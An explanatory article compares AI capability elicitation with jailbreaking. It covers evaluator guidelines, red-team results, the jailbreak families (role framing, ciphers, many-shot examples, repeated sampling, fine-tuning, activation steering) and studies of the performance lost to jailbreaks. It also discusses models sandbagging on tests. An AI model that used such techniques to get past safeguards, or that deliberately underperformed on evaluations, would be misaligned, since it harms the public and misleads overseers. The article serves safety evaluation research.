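# Capability Elicitation and Jailbreaking: Why the Same Prompting Is Called Evaluation or Attack

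## What elicitation and jailbreaking mean

Capability elicitation is an evaluator's effort to get an AI model to perform a task about as well as it can. Jailbreaking is prompting a model in a way that gets past its safeguards, the measures its developer has put in place to stop it from giving harmful help. Company safety teams and government institutes practise elicitation, mainly to learn how dangerous a model could be if misused. Hobbyists, security researchers and people who want harmful help jailbreak models that are already on the market. Both practices involve changing the wording of a request, or the tools around the model, until the model does something it did not do at first.

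A mild case from April 2023 fits both descriptions. *Jailbreaking AI chatbots is tech's new pastime* (The Star, 2023) reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT declined to explain how to pick a lock, saying that lock-picking was illegal. When a user put the same question inside a role-play, the chatbot gave step-by-step instructions (Fortune, 2023). The user changed only the text around the question and needed no special software or retraining.

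An evaluator would record this as a capability found. In March 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published guidelines that sort a model's test failures by how easily more work would fix them (METR, 2024). Faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept counts as a "real" failure. Ethical refusals count as "spurious" failures, as does a software bug that cuts off the task instructions before the model receives them. An evaluator who meets a spurious failure may fix the cause and run the task again, patch the failure and carry on, or count the run as a success. Under these guidelines, the evaluator would disregard the refusal about the lock and treat the answer as the measure of the model's ability. METR called its recommendations informed guesses and had not yet confirmed the categories by experiment, so the guidelines are good evidence of how evaluators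 think about refusals but weaker evidence that this thinking is right.

A security report would record the same exchange as a broken safeguard. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington national security think tank CNAS, describes guardrails that ought to stop a model from answering, and jailbreaks as added text that tricks the system into answering anyway. On this view, the model failed by answering when it should have refused. Fortune gave both views, noting that the tactics may yield dangerous information but also show the models' capacity and limits.

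Whether a prompting technique is called elicitation or jailbreaking can depend on little more than who is writing. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that consistently gave instructions for making a weapon when the request was in an unusual encoding, a weakness discovered only after release. Most security teams would call this a jailbreak, but the Singapore document discusses it under the assessment of dangerous capabilities, as an example of how often developers learn late what their systems can and will do.

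### How a model comes to refuse

A language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, when it learns to predict the text in an enormous collection of documents. If the collection covers chemistry, programming and locksmithing, the model gains some skill in each, without anyone selecting those skills individually. The developer then trains the model further, in a stage called post-training, to make it a usable assistant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes pretraining on internet text, other datasets and material that other models generated, followed by post-training towards the values in a document that the company calls Claude's constitution. Refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests, is part of post-training, so the model has already learned the subjects those requests are about.

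Developers add further safeguards outside the model. Classifiers are separate AI systems that check a model's inputs and outputs and block whatever looks dangerous. In July 2026, Anthropic listed classifiers among the protections on Claude Fable 5, alongside access controls, safety training and offline monitoring. The company can also adjust when a classifier blocks a request. It keeps what it calls a safety margin, blocking some requests that are probably harmless to be surer of catching the harmful ones, but a wider margin annoys more legitimate users.

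This arrangement allows one model to be released in two versions that behave differently. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, share the same underlying model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Fable, the public version, has classifiers that block high-risk cybersecurity work and most biology research, and an older Claude model answers the blocked requests instead. Organizations that pass a vetting programme can use Mythos, which has looser safeguards in those fields. Safeguards can also change between releases of the public version. Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1 had, though Anthropic calls its safeguards equally robust. A user whose question was blocked in September might therefore have got an answer in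 November without a jailbreak.

Developers also keep a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training that the public never sees. They use it for testing and sometimes share it with outside evaluators. They need it because they can learn almost nothing about a model's ability from a refusal. A model that declines to plan an attack might be incapable of planning it or very good at it. In testing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that several of its biological and chemical weapons evaluations were prone to what it calls "refusal-based underperformance", and it took some of the reported scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot.

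In another evaluation, Anthropic tested two versions of Claude Opus 5 on running a harmful influence campaign. The helpful-only version fell well short of being able to run such an operation on its own, while the fully trained version continued to refuse. The first result measures capability, while the refusal reflects the model's safeguards and would have looked much the same if the model had been far more capable.

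Even a helpful-only model can refuse tasks or underperform on them. Anthropic's helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5.1 did so on a small fraction of biology tasks, though the company did not think this changed its conclusions. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling untrusted AI systems, anticipates that a model may develop an aversion to harmful tasks that nobody trained into it.

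Outsiders who have only the public version have a harder time measuring what a model can do. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that on a test called Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on the tasks that its safeguard classifiers diverted to an older model, and 22.0% overall. None of these figures alone measures what Fable 5 can do. The overall figure mixes two models, and a score taken with the classifiers off would describe a product that the public cannot use.

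### The main terms

Such difficulties are why a capability is defined as what a model can do under specified conditions of prompting, tools and training, whether or not it does so by default. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, argues that a capability claim that omits how the researchers elicited the behavior is only a claim about one test set-up. For example, in 2023 ChatGPT could explain lock-picking when prompted with the role-play, but not when asked the plain question.

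Capability elicitation is a search over those conditions. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes it as work to "unlock or enhance" abilities that are latent in a model after training. An evaluator might let the model run code, or have it write several answers and keep the best. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. Redwood Research instead defines elicitation by its purpose, as a procedure that puts an upper bound on how well a model might perform once people are using it. Work that meets the first definition may not meet the second, because an evaluator can raise a score considerably without learning how much higher it could go.

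That remaining distance, the elicitation gap, is the difference between the performance an evaluation found and the performance that more effort would have found. Suppose one team gives a model 100 programming problems and no tools, and the model solves 30. A second team lets the same model run its code and correct its mistakes, and it solves 55. The first evaluation had a gap of at least 25 problems, and possibly more, because a third team could do better still. Since a single evaluation can't show the full size of the gap, METR's guidelines call for evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and METR suggests that another team later try to beat it.

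A jailbreak, also called a bypass, is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, as the role-play did with the lock. Some jailbreaks work for one request and fail for the next. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of prohibited requests. The best-known early example, which CNAS describes, was text that users of the first ChatGPT could add to almost any question, including ones about hacking, weapons or sexual content.

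How wide the range must be is a matter of convention. When Anthropic invited people to attack a prototype of its classifiers, it set ten forbidden questions and counted a jailbreak as universal only if one technique got all ten answered. No participant managed it. Breadth matters to developers because they expect serious misuse to take many queries, so a trick that works only once would be of little help. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 report on its stricter safeguards that someone trying to build a weapon with a model's guidance would probably need dozens of queries over weeks or months.

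Red teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary would, normally with the owner's agreement. CNAS reports that in April 2026 a red team at the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. Earlier that year, red teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on Anthropic's defences and found narrower jailbreaks but no universal one. These times are not directly comparable because they depend on the attackers' skill and methods as well as on the defences.

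Red teamers play the adversary, whether they are attacking a model's safeguards or measuring its abilities. The biologists and chemists who red-teamed Mythos 5.1 were measuring abilities, and they generally worked with a helpful-only snapshot, which had no refusal training to defeat. They tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and rated its uplift, meaning how far it took them beyond what other available tools allow. The biology experts gave it a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, which means that it saves an expert meaningful time.

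An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 3.3, is one whose parameters are public, so anyone can run and retrain it. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output. "Open-source" is a wider term, which in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also covers the code and training data. Classifiers and monitoring can protect a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but anyone who downloads the parameters can run the model without either safeguard. Refusal training remains in the downloaded parameters, though METR expects that a small amount of further training will usually remove it. AISI's report, citing outside data, puts open-source models between four and eight months behind the leading proprietary ones.

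### Where the two words came from

"Jailbreak" probably entered computing through the Unix operating system, where an administrator could confine a program to one part of the file system, the "jail". The modern sense comes from phones. In July 2007, within days of the first iPhone's release, developers released a tool that removed Apple's restrictions on it, and owners later used such tools to install software that Apple had not approved. Apple regarded this as a breach of its licence agreement. Many owners just wanted features that their phones lacked, some of which Apple later added.

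The word "jailbreaking" had reached chatbots by the end of 2022. Willison (2022) wrote in *A new AI game*, a post dated 4 December about getting ChatGPT to suggest crimes, that the chatbot had launched less than a week earlier. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* collected the methods that users had found by the end of the first day. Its main argument, which an evaluator could also have made, is that people will find a way to use any underlying ability a system has, and that no amount of adjusting the output will remove that ability. The comparison with phones was loose from the start, because iPhone owners alter the software on a device they have bought, whereas ChatGPT users send text to a company's computers and leave the model unchanged.

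"Elicitation" is the older term, and for most of its history it applied to people. Lawyers elicit testimony from witnesses, anthropologists elicit beliefs, and intelligence officers use the word for collecting information from human sources. The term entered AI in the 1980s, when companies first tried to sell expert systems (programs meant to imitate a specialist's judgement). Knowledge engineers questioned specialists and turned their answers into a form that a computer could use. They called the questioning knowledge elicitation. Evaluators of language models now elicit from the model what it learned from human writing.

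By early 2024 the two words named separate lines of work. techUK (2024), the British technology trade association, listed "capabilities elicitation" and "jailbreaking" as neighbouring items in the UK institute's research programme. The separation has never been complete. *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (Brown, Balehannina and colleagues, 2025) uses "elicitation" in another sense, for an automated search for tasks on which models fail, and one area it covers is a standard jailbreaking benchmark. On a sample of 50 harmful requests, its elicitation method had an attack success rate of 32%, compared with 12% for an earlier automated attack.

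The histories of the two terms don't make elicitation respectable and jailbreaking not. People have jailbroken their own phones for harmless reasons, and intelligence officers have elicited information from people who didn't want to give it. The difference between the two practices may lie in the act or in the actor. Anthropic leans towards the actor in the related field of penetration testing, where specialists break into computer systems to find their weaknesses. It writes that legitimate and harmful work differ in context: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" This answer is less obviously right for prompting a model, because people with and without permission can type the same words and get the same reply.

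The two terms also imply different assumptions about the model, which may or may not be true. "Elicitation" suggests that the model already has the ability and that a refusal merely hides it. "Jailbreak" emphasizes the barrier and implies that it is part of what the developer built, and that the answer behind it is something the system was not supposed to produce.

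## Elicitation is measured against what an attacker could do

An evaluator can nearly always get a little more out of a model by rewording the task again, adding a tool or training the model further, so evaluators need a rule for when to stop. For dangerous abilities, several large developers consider the work sufficient once the evaluator has put in about as much effort as someone misusing the model would. This standard links elicitation to attack by definition, regardless of how similar their methods are.

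### METR's guidelines

METR, formerly ARC Evals, made an early attempt to define what counts as enough elicitation in its March 2024 guidelines. It gave three reasons for not testing a model exactly as its developer supplies it. Someone might modify the model after the developer publishes it, or after stealing it. Users of a widely released model will try many approaches, and it is hard to put an upper limit on what they can achieve with clever prompting and tools. The developer might have adjusted the model to fail the particular tests while keeping most of the underlying ability.

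The evaluator uses two sets of tasks, a development set for practice and a test set for the final score. The first step is basic elicitation, which includes fine-tuning the model (briefly training it further) so that it follows instructions and uses tools properly. It also includes scaffolding, the software that lets the model act. The scaffolding must at least let the model reason step by step, run commands and see the results, and keep track of a long job.

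Next, the evaluator reads through the failures on the development set and works on their causes. Besides "spurious" and "real" failures, METR has a third category, "tradeoffs", for habits that help on some tasks and hurt on others. A model may check each step so carefully that it uses up its allowance of text before finishing. This stage can end once the evaluator has dealt with all the spurious failures and every other major type, or has dealt with the five biggest causes and keeps finding new ones. On the test set, the evaluator may still fix spurious failures but not real ones.

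Counting ethical refusals as spurious makes sense if the evaluator is trying to measure what an attacker could do. Someone who can retrain the model could easily remove its refusals, so letting refusals lower the score would underestimate what that person could do with it. METR's rule about repeated runs also favors higher scores. Evaluators may exclude or redo faulty runs, but METR treats a significant drop in the total as a result of this as evidence of gaming. METR also guards against inflated scores, for example by excluding tasks whose solutions the model has memorized.

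The process ends with a report that explains each failure on the test set, and an outsider can check the explanations against transcripts of the runs. The evaluators also declare that they know of no easy, dramatic improvement, but METR acknowledges in a footnote that if another team tried 100 strategies, one might bring large gains within a week. It does not ask evaluators to rule this out. The users of a popular model could try far more than 100. METR addresses this with a safety margin, which the evaluators must declare sufficient.

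*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities. It counts following METR's guidelines as indirect evidence, of limited reliability, that elicitation was adequate. Any such guidelines also go out of date. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) points out that elicitation techniques improve so quickly that it is hard to write rules that would guarantee adequate elicitation.

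### The attacker in the definition

Google DeepMind's research agenda, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), defines capability elicitation in almost the same words as METR but changes how much enhancement after training an evaluation should assume. METR wanted a score that reflected what a model could do with "plausible amounts" of enhancement, while Google DeepMind specifies an amount "comparable to what a motivated bad actor would carry out". The enhancement can be fine-tuning, better prompting or more computing time for each answer. In its discussion of monitoring, the agenda also uses the word "elicitation" for attacks, calling users' attempts at misuse "elicitation attempts".

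In one of the agenda's examples, Glazunov and Brand improved performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times, using techniques that included tools and step-by-step reasoning. A developer that stopped testing early and released a model based on the lower score would have missed an improvement that its users could find.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* acknowledges that the definition doesn't specify how much elicitation is enough, since there will always be some way to improve a model's performance at a task. Evaluators could work harder than any likely attacker, but the paper describes this as probably too conservative and a poor use of effort. It leaves the right amount as an open question. Much depends on which bad actor the evaluator has in mind, since a lone amateur and a state intelligence agency could both be motivated.

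Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, accepts that others may put significantly more effort into eliciting dangerous abilities than the company puts into assessing them. The company therefore aims to make its evaluations conservative. It sets "alert thresholds" designed to give warning before a model reaches a critical level of capability, and it may test more often if progress uses up the margin. With this approach, the company does not need to match an attacker's effort, but it does need a good estimate of how much less effort it has made.

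Google DeepMind makes an exception for AI research, where it does not need to measure a model against what an outside attacker could do. As a leading AI company, it does not expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into that work than it does, so it may judge a model partly by how much it speeds up the company's own researchers.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) ties effort to attackers more directly. It calls for the resources evaluators apply to elicitation to be "extrapolated out to those available to actors in threat models". A threat model describes who might cause a harm, by what route and with what means. A test for misuse by a small criminal group therefore requires less effort than a test for misuse by a government. "Extrapolated" suggests that Microsoft need not spend as much as a government would, if it can estimate what the extra spending would find.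 The clause gives no method for making this estimate. The framework also provides for at least a preliminary reassessment every six months, to account for better fine-tuning and tools.

Microsoft already had this clause when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the published frameworks of 12 companies for SaferAI. One criterion was whether a company justifies its elicitation as comprehensive enough to match the efforts of potential attackers. OpenAI scored 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75%, Google DeepMind, Meta and G42 50%, and Amazon 25%. xAI, Nvidia, Magic, Naver and Cohere scored zero. The scores rate written commitments, so a company may test more or less thoroughly than its score suggests.

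OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most detailed version of the clause. Its evaluations are meant to approximate everything the adversary in OpenAI's threat model could extract from the model. Evaluators use the most capable settings, the best available scaffolding and a version of the model that almost never refuses. They aim for the high end of what attackers would achieve and adjust for the access attackers will have. For example, if OpenAI plans to publish the model's parameters, they also fine-tune it.

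OpenAI still regards the result of any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. Its newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union, repeats the point. OpenAI continues to use the older framework alongside it. The company has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out.

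### When a test can limit the estimate of risk

OpenAI's lower bound is compatible with the upper bound in Redwood Research's definition of elicitation, because Redwood attaches conditions to its bound and OpenAI is describing what happens as those conditions change. Redwood distinguishes "human-bounding" elicitation, which puts an upper limit on what people could do with a model, from "generalization-bounding" elicitation, which puts an upper limit on what the model might do in situations the testers did not give it.

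The human-bounding argument has three premises:

1. The model and the conditions of its use stay as they were during the test.
2. The testers have at least as much labour and skill as the attackers they stand in for.
3. Performance on the test tasks is a good guide to the harm in question.

If all three premises hold, attackers should get no further than the testers did. To illustrate the second, Redwood Research imagines a red team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists. The team probably has more members than there are such terrorists, and its members are probably more skilled. The comparison would be much less reassuring if the attackers were a state's professional hackers, or thousands of users who shared their discoveries. In either case, a developer has to guess the number and ability of people it cannot observe.

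The third premise is a problem for all testing of dangerous abilities. Evaluators cannot ethically have an amateur build a biological weapon to see whether a model helps. As *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes, they may instead test whether the model helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice exam on part of the process. Even if a red team works harder than any attacker would to get good exam results from the model, it may still learn little about how the model would perform in a laboratory.

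The first premise fails most predictably, because methods keep improving after a model's release. Testers would have to match everyone who might invent a better technique, and Redwood Research doubts that any developer could substitute for the whole machine learning research community. Its partial answer is to repeat the test from time to time. Testers can read the same published research as a lone attacker, so repeated tests let them keep pace with that attacker. Between tests, the developer assumes that conditions stay the same. This works while the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can restrict it after a bad result. Once the parameters are public, a new test can still show that the model has become more dangerous, but the developer can't recall the copies.

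Generalization-bounding elicitation deals with a different adversary, the model itself. The main worry is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. *Safety case template for frontier AI* treats sandbagging as less relevant when a developer is arguing only about misuse. It still matters somewhat, because an attacker's prompt could bring out an ability that a model had withheld from its evaluators.

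One way to avoid such underperformance is to prompt a helpful-only model. The developer lists the reasons a model might do badly in a test, such as sandbagging, an aversion to harmful tasks, or a habit of imitating humans where a better strategy exists. It then argues that helpful-only training would have exposed and removed most of these behaviors, and that the rest are unlikely. According to Redwood Research, the weak point is a model that sandbags on only a few strategically important tasks, which helpful-only training might never include. Redwood thought that the models of the time were not capable enough to sandbag so selectively. A developer has to make that judgement again for each new model, and it gets harder to defend as models improve.

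The other way is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself. For this to work, a model that would underperform in the final test must also underperform during training, the training must penalize that underperformance, and the penalty must change the behavior. Redwood Research gives a case in which the first condition fails. A developer has ten dangerous tasks and uses five for training and five for testing. If the model sandbags on only one task, and that task is in the test set, the training never penalizes the sandbagging.

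The training signal can also be too weak. People who write training examples can't demonstrate a strategy better than any they know. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the people who attempted the same tasks. A model trained to copy the human approach might therefore do worse than it could. Reinforcement learning avoids the need for examples by rewarding a model for good results, but a model could avoid the most promising strategies so that training never rewards them.

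Researchers can test some of this directly. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) built models that performed well only when a prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without it. If a method works on many such models, there is some reason to trust it on a model whose abilities are unknown. The paper warns that it might understate the difficulties. Redwood Research adds that a model that came to sandbag on its own might do so through a different mechanism from one that researchers installed. The test also can't reveal an ability that researchers have no way of bringing out.

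### One model, two kinds of release

A hypothetical case shows how much the threat model matters. A red team of ten people has twelve weeks to test a model on 100 hacking exercises. The developer has decided that the model needs stronger safeguards if attackers could get it to solve at least 60 of them.

Suppose first that the developer plans to offer the model only through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model on the developer's servers. Attackers can reword their requests, build scaffolding and pay for more computing time, but they can't retrain the model. The red team uses the same methods on a helpful-only version to learn what an attacker would gain if the refusals failed. After twelve weeks, the model solves 45 exercises. The developer will test again in six months and, going by past progress, expects better methods to yield at most eight more solutions by then, for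 a total of 53, which is below the threshold. Redwood's conditions roughly hold, provided that the ten testers outmatch the likely attackers, and the developer can restrict access if the next test goes badly.

Now suppose that the developer intends to publish the parameters. Attackers will be able to retrain the model, so the red team must fine-tune it for hacking. OpenAI calls this malicious fine-tuning when it does it to its own models. The team still has twelve weeks, which it must divide between training, prompting and scaffolding. It reaches 54 solutions and suspects that longer training would have produced more. The decision is the same whether the model gained the ability to find the nine extra solutions from the training or had it all along. The allowance for six months of better methods already brings the total to 62.

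Six months is also too short a period for an open-weight release. People can keep using their copies for as long as they find them worthwhile, and at the same rate of improvement, two years would add 32 solutions instead of eight. A larger budget would let the red team train the model better today, but not test it with methods that nobody has invented yet. The developer would have to forecast those methods or accept that its test covers only the first months after release.

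The API figure also depends on nobody stealing the parameters and on the terms of access staying the same. A thief could do everything that users of an open-weight model can. If the developer adds fine-tuning to the API after release, some attackers will gain a method that the red team left out. Both OpenAI and Microsoft list the introduction of fine-tuning among the changes that can require a new assessment, even though the underlying model is the same.

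## The methods the two practices share

An evaluator who tries to match an attacker's effort usually ends up using many of the same methods, such as role framing. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) used role framing for both purposes in one experiment. One of its ten ordinary prompting strategies asked a Claude model to analyse a question as an expert in the field. Seven of its 28 jailbreaks also used a persona, but to help get a request past the model's safeguards.

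Five families of method appear regularly under both names, and two belong mainly to one side.

| Family of method | As elicitation | As jailbreaking or attack |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | Correctly solved problems help the model solve the next one | Examples of a model complying make it likelier to comply again |
| Role framing | The model reasons as a specialist | The model takes on a persona that seems exempt from its usual rules |
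| Repeated sampling | The evaluator takes many answers and keeps the best | The attacker asks again until a request gets through |
| Fine-tuning | The evaluator trains the model to estimate the worst case | The attacker trains the model to use the result |
| Changes to internal activations | The changes steer the model towards better answers | The changes steer the model away from refusing |
| Tools and scaffolding | Mostly evaluators, who want the model to complete long tasks | Less common, although scaffolding can also weaken refusals |
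| Disguised text | Seldom useful, since a helpful-only model has few refusals to get around | Mostly attackers, who want to hide a request from safeguards |

Worked examples were a standard way to raise scores well before anyone used them as a jailbreak. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes examples and step-by-step reasoning as ways to get better answers. To reduce the "elicitation overhang", meaning ability that prompting leaves unused, it adds a method that changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) used worked examples as an attack, putting up to 200 of them on a forbidden topic into one prompt.

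Evaluators and attackers who use repeated sampling differ in which answer they keep. An evaluator wants the most accurate one, while an attacker may at first settle for anything that isn't a refusal. *Divide, Consult, Conquer*, a Microsoft study (Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), lists repeated sampling among the usual jailbreaking techniques, alongside role-play and encoding.

The last two rows of the table describe tendencies, which have exceptions. Evaluators build scaffolding to make a model more capable, but it can also make the model more compliant. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites a test in which attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded 12% of the time in an ordinary chat. When the same model controlled a web browser, it carried out 74% of the harmful requests without any jailbreak. An evaluator who adds a browser to improve a score may therefore remove some refusals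 by accident.

Disguising text is more clearly an attacker's method. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks in the Anthropic experiment used ciphers, which rewrite a request so that safeguards fail to recognize it. Evaluators need such disguises when testing the safeguards themselves, but a disguise doesn't help a model reason about biology and may hinder it.

### Getting an answer and getting a good one

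A prompt can get a model to answer at all, and it can make the answer better. The role-play about the lock got ChatGPT to answer but would not have made its instructions more accurate. A request for step-by-step reasoning mainly improves the answer. Jailbreakers and evaluators often need both, although people associate jailbreakers with getting an answer and evaluators with improving it. An evaluator who has only the public version of a model must deal with its refusals, and an attacker gains little from wrong instructions.

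Nikolić and colleagues reworded a school arithmetic problem about two workers' cargo to be about drug trafficking, so that a model would refuse it. After a jailbreak, the model answered and showed its working in detail, but it gave a difference of 7 kilograms when the correct answer was 20. A test that counted only refusals would have recorded the jailbreak as a complete success.

*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into an evaluation of dangerous capabilities. It divides misuse into three stages: the model has hazardous knowledge, the attacker bypasses its safeguards, and the output is specific enough to act on. METR's guidelines would have an evaluator set refusals aside, but *FUSE* includes them in what it measures. It also reports how often models comply separately from how usable their answers are. Among 12 commercial models tested on chemistry and biology,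 some with similar knowledge differed markedly in how well they resisted attack. When the more resistant models did comply, their answers were no less usable.

A simple formula combines the two jobs:

performance reached = pass rate × (1 − jailbreak tax) × normal performance

The pass rate is the share of requests that get an answer instead of a refusal or a block. The jailbreak tax is the share of normal performance that the model loses on the requests that get through. Suppose a model normally answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a jailbreak has a pass rate of 60% and a tax of 25%. The model then answers 60 of the questions, and its accuracy on those falls from 80% to 60%, so the attacker gets 36 correct answers.

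This calculation assumes that a question's chance of getting through is independent of how well the model would answer it. The assumption can easily fail. Suppose that 50 of the 100 questions are easy and the model gets them all right, while it gets 30 of the 50 hard ones. For a jailbreak with a 50% pass rate and no tax, the formula predicts 40 correct answers. The attacker would get 50 if only the easy questions got through, and 30 if only the hard ones did. Classifiers that mostly stop specialized questions would therefore leave an attacker with more correct answers than the formula predicts, but few useful ones.

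Nikolić and colleagues found no clear correlation between how often an attack succeeded and how much it reduced performance, which is some evidence for treating the two quantities as separate. But they compared whole attacks, which leaves open whether the questions the model answers under any one attack are a fair sample of the questions an attacker would ask.

### How large the tax is

Measuring the tax requires questions with known answers and a version of the model that answers them freely. Requests for weapons instructions meet neither condition, so Nikolić and colleagues used mathematics problems and multiple-choice biology questions that models normally answer. They made the models refuse these questions, applied eight jailbreaks and compared the resulting scores with the original ones.

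Attacks that used a second model to rewrite the request reduced accuracy the most, by up to 92%. Other methods, including fine-tuning and large numbers of worked examples, reduced it only a little. For most attacks, the loss was similarly high across three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, so using a more capable model did not seem to reduce it.

If this had held for later models, it would have given developers some reassurance, because an attacker who defeated the safeguards would often have been left with a much weaker model. To test whether it did, Zhu and colleagues collected 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red teamers who had attacked safeguards in actual use, and applied them to questions from five science benchmarks, chiefly in biology. The researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and ran Opus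 4.6 a second time at maximum reasoning effort.

They then combined the attacks with ordinary elicitation. For every combination of model, benchmark and jailbreak, they tried ten ordinary prompting strategies and kept the best score. The strategies included asking for an explanation, having the model criticize its own answer, and telling it to decode any disguised text before starting on the question. To keep the comparison fair, they did the same for the models without a jailbreak. No strategy was best in more than about a fifth of the cases. With only one strategy, a researcher would have measured a score several percentage points below what an attacker could get on most jailbreaks.

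When jailbroken, Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal performance across five benchmarks, while Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost 7.7%. About two thirds of Opus 4.6's loss came from one benchmark, on planning DNA cloning, where its score dropped from 97.0% to 73.2%. Its average loss on the other four was about 3.5%. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 at maximum effort outscored Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on all five benchmarks.

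Ciphers explain much of the difference between the models. Haiku 4.5 often could not decode the question, so it never reached the biology, whereas the Opus models could decode most of the ciphers and still answer. This may also explain why the two studies disagree about capable models. A second model that rewrites a question can lose information that no target model can recover, whereas the jailbreaks in the Anthropic experiment used fixed transformations that kept the question intact for any model able to decode it. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

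The strongest attack in the set used text found by automated search. On the three models that Anthropic protects with classifiers, it got 92% to 100% of a sample of 25 harmful biology requests past the classifiers and reduced performance by less than 5%. More complex ciphers got past the classifiers at least half the time, but reduced the model's performance by roughly a third. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a developer arguing that its model is safe should not assume that jailbreaks will make the model much less capable.

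That conclusion is well supported for the tasks tested, but those were harmless multiple-choice questions. A model can sometimes pick the right option without being able to produce a complete plan. The experiment also covered only one company's models, and most of the 28 jailbreaks do not defeat Anthropic's current classifiers.

In a preliminary test on agentic tasks, where the model used tools and directed other agents, the loss was much larger. A helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 normally scored 58.6% on 30 open-ended biology tasks. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by an average of 40%, with losses ranging from 1.7% to 75.6%. Refusals should account for little of this, because the version was helpful-only. The 40% is still a rough figure, because the agents lapsed into plain text in a quarter to three quarters of the turns they were supposed to keep in cipher, which a monitor would have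 noticed. An attacker who adapted the jailbreaks more skilfully might also lose less performance.

### The formula with these figures

To compare the cases, we assume that every model normally scores 80% and, purely for illustration, that every jailbreak gets half of its requests answered.

| Case | Pass rate | Jailbreak tax | Performance reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, average jailbreak | 50% | 33.1% | 26.8% |
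| Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, average jailbreak | 50% | 7.7% | 36.9% |
| Opus 4.6 on agentic tasks, preliminary figure | 50% | 40.0% | 24.0% |
| Helpful-only model without a jailbreak | 100% | 0% | 80.0% |

The helpful-only model scores more than twice as high as the jailbroken Opus 4.6. An outside tester who took 36.9% as the measure of that model's ability would have an elicitation gap of 43.1 percentage points. Refusals and blocks account for 40 of those points, and the jailbreak tax for only 3.1. For Haiku 4.5, the tax accounts for 13.2 points. As models become more capable, safeguards account for more of the gap between the performance an outsider can elicit and the model's full performance, at least on tasks of this kind.

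Attackers can also try again. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of getting through, 87.5% of requests will get through within three attempts, which raises the Opus 4.6 figure to 64.6%. Real attempts are not independent, and repeated failures give the developer more chances to detect the attacker. Still, retrying helps more with getting past refusals than with getting correct answers, because an attacker can easily recognize a refusal but may lack the expertise to tell a wrong answer from a right one.

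The 80% in the last row is idealized, since even helpful-only models sometimes refuse or underperform, but it is the more useful number for a developer deciding how strong its safeguards need to be. To measure how well its existing safeguards work, the developer needs the pass rate.

### Changing the model instead of the prompt

People who hold a model's parameters can also fine-tune the model or alter its activations while it runs. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) call such methods "tampering attacks" and propose using them to evaluate models. They compare this to structural engineering, where a building must withstand loads several times greater than it will carry in use. Prompting can show only that a model is at least as dangerous as the worst behavior found so far. Tampering puts the model under greater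 stress, so it may give a more cautious estimate of what some future prompt could achieve, even for a model whose parameters will never be public.

To test the idea, they used 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge, in this case of hazardous biology. They ran five prompting attacks and six tampering attacks on the models and measured how much performance each restored. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompting attack on 64 of the 65 versions. It also did at least as well as a private prompting attack from the UK's AI Security Institute on 60 of them.

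Prompting and tampering gave very different results on one version. The model answered 70% of the hazardous biology questions correctly before unlearning and 26% afterwards, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The best prompting attack raised this to 28%, and the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. An evaluator who used only prompts would have reported that the unlearning worked.

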